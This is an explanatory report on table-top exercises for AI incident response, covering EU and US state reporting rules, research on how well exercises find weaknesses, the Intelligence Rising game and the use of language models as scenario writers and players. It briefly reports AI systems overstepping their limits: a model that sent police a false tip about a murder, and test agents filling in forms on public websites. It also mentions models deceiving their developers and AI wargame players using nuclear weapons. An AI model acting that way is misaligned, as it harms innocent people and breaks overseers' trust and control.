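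The European Commission's code is also the most specific about who is responsible for risks. Under the code, the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks, including the response to serious incidents, and at least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how they do so. An exercise should include both kinds of executive, because they will probably disagree about when to withdraw a profitable model.

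Meeting the code's reporting deadlines is also a good exercise objective. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report must cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in them, as far as the company knows. A facilitator can give the players incomplete evidence and see whether they produce a usable report in time.

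California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Under the law, as excerpted by METR, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the framework must outline the company's incident response systems and be reviewed every year. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. According to a California State Assembly committee document, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

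New York largely copied this approach. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, notes that the duty to publish a framework uses the same language as California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to describe in detail how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but does not mention rehearsing the response. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state office in charge may later ask for more information, including plans and protocols, and could presumably ask for exercise results.

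New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident narrowly, as one that involves death or injury, the harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This definition excludes incidents such as Claude's false police tip, so companies that rehearse only the incidents they must legally report will miss most of the failures they are likely to have.

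The Illinois governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act requires much the same framework as the other two states do, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. It mentions drills only in the name of the School Safety Drill Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that both the framework and the audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

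The audit could give exercises a role that the bill doesn't mention. Auditors must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. A framework may say that the head of safety can halt a release, but an auditor would learn more from an after-action report showing that the head of safety and the chief executive each thought the other had to decide. The public might learn less than the auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the company must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report. The bill also requires it to publish the report itself, but lets it redact trade secrets and security details.

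New York and Illinois can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that promises two exercises a year in its framework would have to hold them, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. The lawyers may be just as wary of written findings, which an auditor or a court could later read. If the company therefore held exercises without taking notes, its staff would still get practice, but it would have nothing to enter in the register.

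## How well exercises find real weaknesses

Supporters of table-top exercises claim that the exercises reveal real weaknesses before an emergency does. To test this claim, a researcher would have to record the weaknesses an exercise found, wait for a real incident, and compare them with the weaknesses the incident exposed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a machine-learning system, so the evidence comes mostly from computer security and medicine.

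### What researchers have measured

In a 2024 review, Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and examined 14 on exercises for IT and security staff. Only three discussed assessing the participants, and only one of those used more than the unstructured impressions of observers and facilitators. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions and surveys, but none of the six reported using a specific research method.

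These numbers reflect very poorly on exercises as training, but they are less informative about how well exercises find faults, because Vykopal and colleagues studied teaching and left out papers that used an exercise only to test software or IT systems.

Health researchers have measured more, usually with the Kirkpatrick model, which divides the effects of training into four levels: how participants react, what they learn, whether they behave differently at work, and whether their organisation gets better results. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 13 studies of exercises about disasters with many injured people, and added a level for performance during the exercise. A study could count at several levels.

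| What researchers measured | Studies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 10 |
| Learning | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour at work afterwards | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | 3 |

Only three studies reached either of the last two levels, and only one of the 13 was a randomised trial. None of the levels directly measures whether an exercise found a real weakness. Participants can enjoy a session and learn the response plan well without noticing that the plan is bad.

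Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies, only six of which gave enough information to meet more than half the items on a quality checklist. They describe research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and concludes that exercises are an excellent tool but still need more rigorous evaluation, which leaves the first claim somewhat uncertain.

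### Two exercises before a bombing

Healthcare responders took part in a day-long table-top exercise called Elsa in Manchester on 22 March 2017. The 108 participants, mainly commanders, worked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 imaginary casualties, using a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff carried out the plan in real time for a simulated bombing and gun attack at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

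Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed healthcare staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in England. They received 86 responses, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They most often attributed this to knowing the incident plan and having recently practised a similar scenario.

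The survey asked people how well they thought they and their organisations had done, though Skryabina and colleagues call the results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The staff who attended the exercises may already have had more emergency experience. The survey also compared people who had attended either exercise with people who had attended neither, so it cannot separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the live event.

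It is still a rare case of a real emergency that closely followed an exercise and resembled it. However, the benefit staff reported was practice. The planners had already thought of a bombing with many casualties, so the study is weak evidence that exercises reveal anything planners did not know.

### Checking findings against real incidents

A children's intensive care unit in London provides better evidence on how well exercises find weaknesses, although its exercises were live. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 201 sessions over seven years in which staff treated simulated patients on the ward. The staff identified 44 hidden threats, or one every 4.6 sessions. The paper then compared these threats with 1,946 safety incidents that the unit's staff had reported.

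Thirty-four of the 44 threats (77%) had never appeared in an incident report. Knight and colleagues conclude that simulation can find important threats that ordinary reporting misses. That is probably true, but some of the 34 would probably never have hurt anyone. A missing supply of insulin, which the team discovered while treating a simulated cardiac arrest, is dangerous even if no real patient has needed it yet, but a clock that is hard to see may never matter.

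Only 24 of the 1,946 reported incidents, about 1%, resembled a threat from the simulations. Knight and colleagues could assign a cause to 806 of the incidents, and 512 of those (64%) involved medication, mostly recording errors and spillages. Only three of the 44 threats from the simulations involved medication. The simulations uncovered faults that matter in an emergency, but a ward that relied on them alone would have missed most of its everyday mistakes. Similarly, an insurer that rehearses only dramatic failures of its claims model could miss small, routine errors.

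The number of findings is a poor measure of an exercise's quality. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* reports 106 distinct threats from 74 simulations at another hospital, or 1.43 per simulation, more than six times the London rate. That hospital was probably not six times as dangerous. The list of threats includes a missing step stool and general confusion about roles, which another team might not have recorded.

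### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, team members assume that their planned project has already failed and list plausible reasons. It resembles a table-top exercise without the injects. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that many projects fail because people with doubts keep quiet during planning, and that the premortem makes it safe for them to speak.

Researchers have tested the premortem in controlled experiments, unlike most table-top exercises. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared it with other ways of criticising a plan. According to a summary in *The premortem*, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five experimental conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing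 pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

People can lose confidence in a plan without finding what is wrong with it. Ten imaginary flaws would have lowered a student's confidence as much as ten real ones, and nobody carried out the plan to check which flaws were real. Klein also cites a 1989 experiment in which imagining that an event had already happened supposedly made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That would be much closer to what a planner wants, but the experimenters could score a reason as correct only if they knew why the event happened.

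A fairer test would use plans that people then carry out. In the first experiment in *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, 52 US Army cadets worked in teams through six field exercises under time pressure, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military method. A company could compare table-top exercises with ordinary planning similarly. Half of its product teams would hold an exercise before a live drill, and the other half would only review the written plan. Observers who didn't know which teams had held an exercise would count the problems each team ran into.

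### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which governments and technology companies compete to develop very powerful AI. Its facilitators ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the themes that recurred across these games. The game offers no evidence about whether a particular hospital or insurer could handle a faulty model.

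The game usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together, and a dice roll typically helps decide whether the final AI system is safe.

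Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Companies tended to side with their home governments, and told those governments that safety was important while often neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system.

The most striking pattern concerns the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced kind of AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many of the players knew about AI safety. (Some players did agree to pause earlier in the game, which often led to better outcomes.)

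One team's refusal to wait might be explained by its particular players, but that explanation is much less likely for a pattern seen over 43 games. However, all the games used essentially the same rules, under which a team wins partly by reaching the goal, so the pattern could come from the rules as easily as from the real incentives they imitate. Some other patterns were partly built in. For example, the designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually struggled to keep up.

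The facilitators think the game makes radical change from AI seem possible, teaches players how rivals see a situation, and makes them humbler about their own plans. They describe these as impressions from talking to players and say that a separate study will use surveys and interviews.

They are also open about the limits:

- The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and regularly exchanged lessons, so their accounts are not independent.
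- They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Much of the rest depends on memory.
- The game gives start-ups only a minor part, although start-ups produced many of the leading AI systems of the period.
- Players were mostly young, well educated and affluent, from Europe and North America, and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders and companies than Western ones.

### What a handful of runs can show

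Most exercises have far fewer runs than Intelligence Rising. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. Suppose that four independent groups play a scenario and all four miss the same problem. If a share *p* of similar groups would miss it, the probability that all four do is *p*⁴. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

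At this confidence level, at least 47% of similar groups would miss the problem in that scenario. This figure describes the groups, not the AI system.

In RAND's exercise, three of the four groups failed to point out that the agents had probably compromised the networks needed for the response. That result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 25% to about 99%. The lower bound is the miss rate *p* that solves 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.05.

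More runs narrow the range slowly, even if every group misses the problem:

| Independent groups, all of which miss it | Lower bound on the share that would miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the groups are independent. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had been independent and had included the choice to delay, the fact that no team delayed would mean that at most about 7% of similar teams would. But the games shared three facilitators, and counting each facilitator as a single observation raises that limit to 63%. The right limit is somewhere in between, but the published account doesn't include enough information to calculate it. Similarly, a company that runs the same scenario twice with the same managers learns less than it would from two independent groups.

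It takes far fewer groups to find a weakness than to measure how common it is. If each group independently has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, one session will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of four groups notices is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Repeating an exercise with different people is therefore worthwhile even with too few sessions for useful statistics. If only one group discovers that nobody has the authority to suspend the claims model, someone can confirm it by checking the company's rules.

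### Four objections

An exercise can only explore failures that its planner has imagined, though defenders usually reply that many findings, such as a missing phone number, do not depend on the script. Planners can also rely less on their own imagination. Chambers and colleagues mention advice to build exercises around weak points found in earlier exercises, such as unclear roles, instead of around a particular disaster. A paper that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed proposes that participants bring their own unsolved problems.

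This defence works well for responding to a failure but not for noticing one. A company that has never considered that a test agent might fill in forms on public websites will not check its logs for that. Planners could use past incidents to test how well they anticipate failures. Someone who does not follow AI news would list 30 ways an agent might misbehave during tests, and a colleague would count how many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 are on the list.

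Another objection is that participants describe what they would do and might not do it. In one simulation at the London intensive care unit, the emergency buzzer made no sound when pressed. In another, staff took more than three minutes to find the keys to the drug cupboard. In a table-top exercise, somebody would have said "I'd press the buzzer" and the discussion would have moved on. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings* likewise says that simulation in the workplace shows care as it happens, not as people speculate it would. Skryabina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which live exercises revealed errors that discussions had missed.

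A live drill can check what people said in a table-top exercise, and this check matters even after a procedure has been corrected. Knight and colleagues describe a hospital that changed its procedure after a simulation of massive blood loss exposed several faults. In a second simulation, staff were unfamiliar with the new procedure and failed to order all the necessary blood products. A discussion might have missed this problem, because staff could have truthfully said that the hospital had a new procedure.

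Senior people can also keep others from speaking up. If the insurer's head of claims says "we would go back to last month's model", a junior engineer who knows that nobody kept a copy may not want to contradict her in front of the board. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) summarises 31 exercises with US health departments, in which RAND researchers saw related problems. According to a review by Chambers and colleagues, the paper advises planners to put people with similar levels of responsibility in small groups, which then share what they discussed. However, another study in the review found that groups divided by role could not answer some kinds of question.

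Holding a premortem or collecting written answers before anyone speaks might help the engineer more than a new seating plan, because everyone has to name a possible problem and nobody has to volunteer as the critic. These remedies are sensible, but the evidence for them is mainly practitioners' experience. A company could easily compare them by collecting anonymous notes after each session and counting the problems that people knew about but did not mention.

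The best evidence concerns the complaint that organisations do not fix the weaknesses they find. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* followed 278 threats that staff had identified in 15 New Zealand hospitals. After three months, the hospitals had resolved 28% of them. They fixed problems with equipment, layout and tasks more often than problems with teamwork or organisation, and smaller hospitals did better than larger ones. This suggests that findings from table-top exercises are less likely to be fixed, because they are mostly about organisation. Such problems, like deciding who may overrule the head of a department, take longer to resolve than buying equipment.

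The London unit did better. It made 43 improvements in response to its 44 threats, and 32 of the threats (73%) did not recur. The two figures measure different things, and a rare threat may not recur simply by chance. Still, the staff who ran the London sessions also put the improvements in place, together with the head of the department, an advantage that others could copy. Some corrections still failed. After a simulation in which a type of breathing-monitor line had run out, the unit improved its ordering of that line, but three similar incidents followed.

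It is fair to blame managers, rather than the exercise, when nobody acts on a finding. But companies pay for exercises to become safer, and a company that doesn't act on a finding still has the same weakness, along with a written record that it knew about it.

### Language models as scenario writers

Language models could make exercises less work to prepare and more frequent. They save the most time on live cyber exercises, for which experts have to build working attacks. According to *AEGIS* (2026), two attack paths for a three-day exercise in 2025 took up to 30 person-months to build. A table-top exercise needs only text, so models save less time on it. MS-ISAC's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025), written for US state and local governments, describes faster and more customisable scenario writing if the user supplies detailed data and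 prompts. Hays and White propose "micro-tabletops", in which a single engineer works through a new attack every week with a model as the facilitator.

The machine-written scenarios in two studies were reasonably good. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), researchers had a model write 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Forty-five workers in ten occupations each rated ten scenarios from their own field, giving an average of 3.70 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.62 for how easily people could act on them. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two reviewers checked 160 scenarios for testing AI agents and noted specific problems in 13. The most common problems were unclear roles or tasks and scenarios filed under the wrong risk.

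For more technical exercises, the surrounding software matters as much as the model. *ScenarioForge* (November 2026) reports that a frontier model got perfect scores for writing usable exercise definitions only inside a system that checked and repaired its output. A facilitator can work around a mistake in a model-written table-top script, such as an inject based on a log that the insurer does not keep, but has to notice it first.

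Language models can produce more scenarios than any planner, but it is less clear that they find failures that people overlook. The raters judged whether scenarios were useful and plausible, and familiar scenarios tend to seem plausible. Before July 2026, raters would probably have given a low score to a scenario in which an AI system under test sends the police a false tip about a murder.

### Language models as players

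Language models can also take part. *AgentBnB* (2025) presents a browser version of the cybersecurity card game *Backdoors & Breaches* with such models as agents, but they may not behave enough like people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a game about a US–China crisis, and the two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. When the models simulated a discussion, the simulated players hardly interacted, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

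Today's models are far more capable, but recent results are still hard to interpret. In one set of simulations by Kenneth Payne, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar from their own game about a border dispute. Their AI players avoided war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. That side used the weapons only after League and Dawson gave it the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and used a different set-up from Payne's, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered.

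In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever replace expert players in games meant to study human decisions. Cohen argues that human players make a game more realistic because they forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and know much less than a language model does.

Better models may learn to imitate some of this, but that would not help an organisation that wants to learn about its own staff. A model playing the insurer's head of claims could be given the entire response plan and would always be available, so the exercise would not reveal that the real head of claims has not read the plan or cannot be reached. Models seem more suitable for playing people outside the organisation, such as a journalist or a supplier who has to answer unexpected questions. They could also play a misbehaving AI agent, which does not need to behave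 like a human, although League and Dawson's results suggest that much would depend on the objective in the prompt.

Exercises that use AI still need people. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) points out that AI output sounds right whether or not it is, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. A facilitator also has to notice when a player stops speaking because their boss is sitting next to them. A model can play a scenario a thousand times overnight, which would give a very precise estimate of how often that model misses a problem. But those runs are not a thousand independent groups of employees, and the insurer needs to know whether its own managers would miss the problem.
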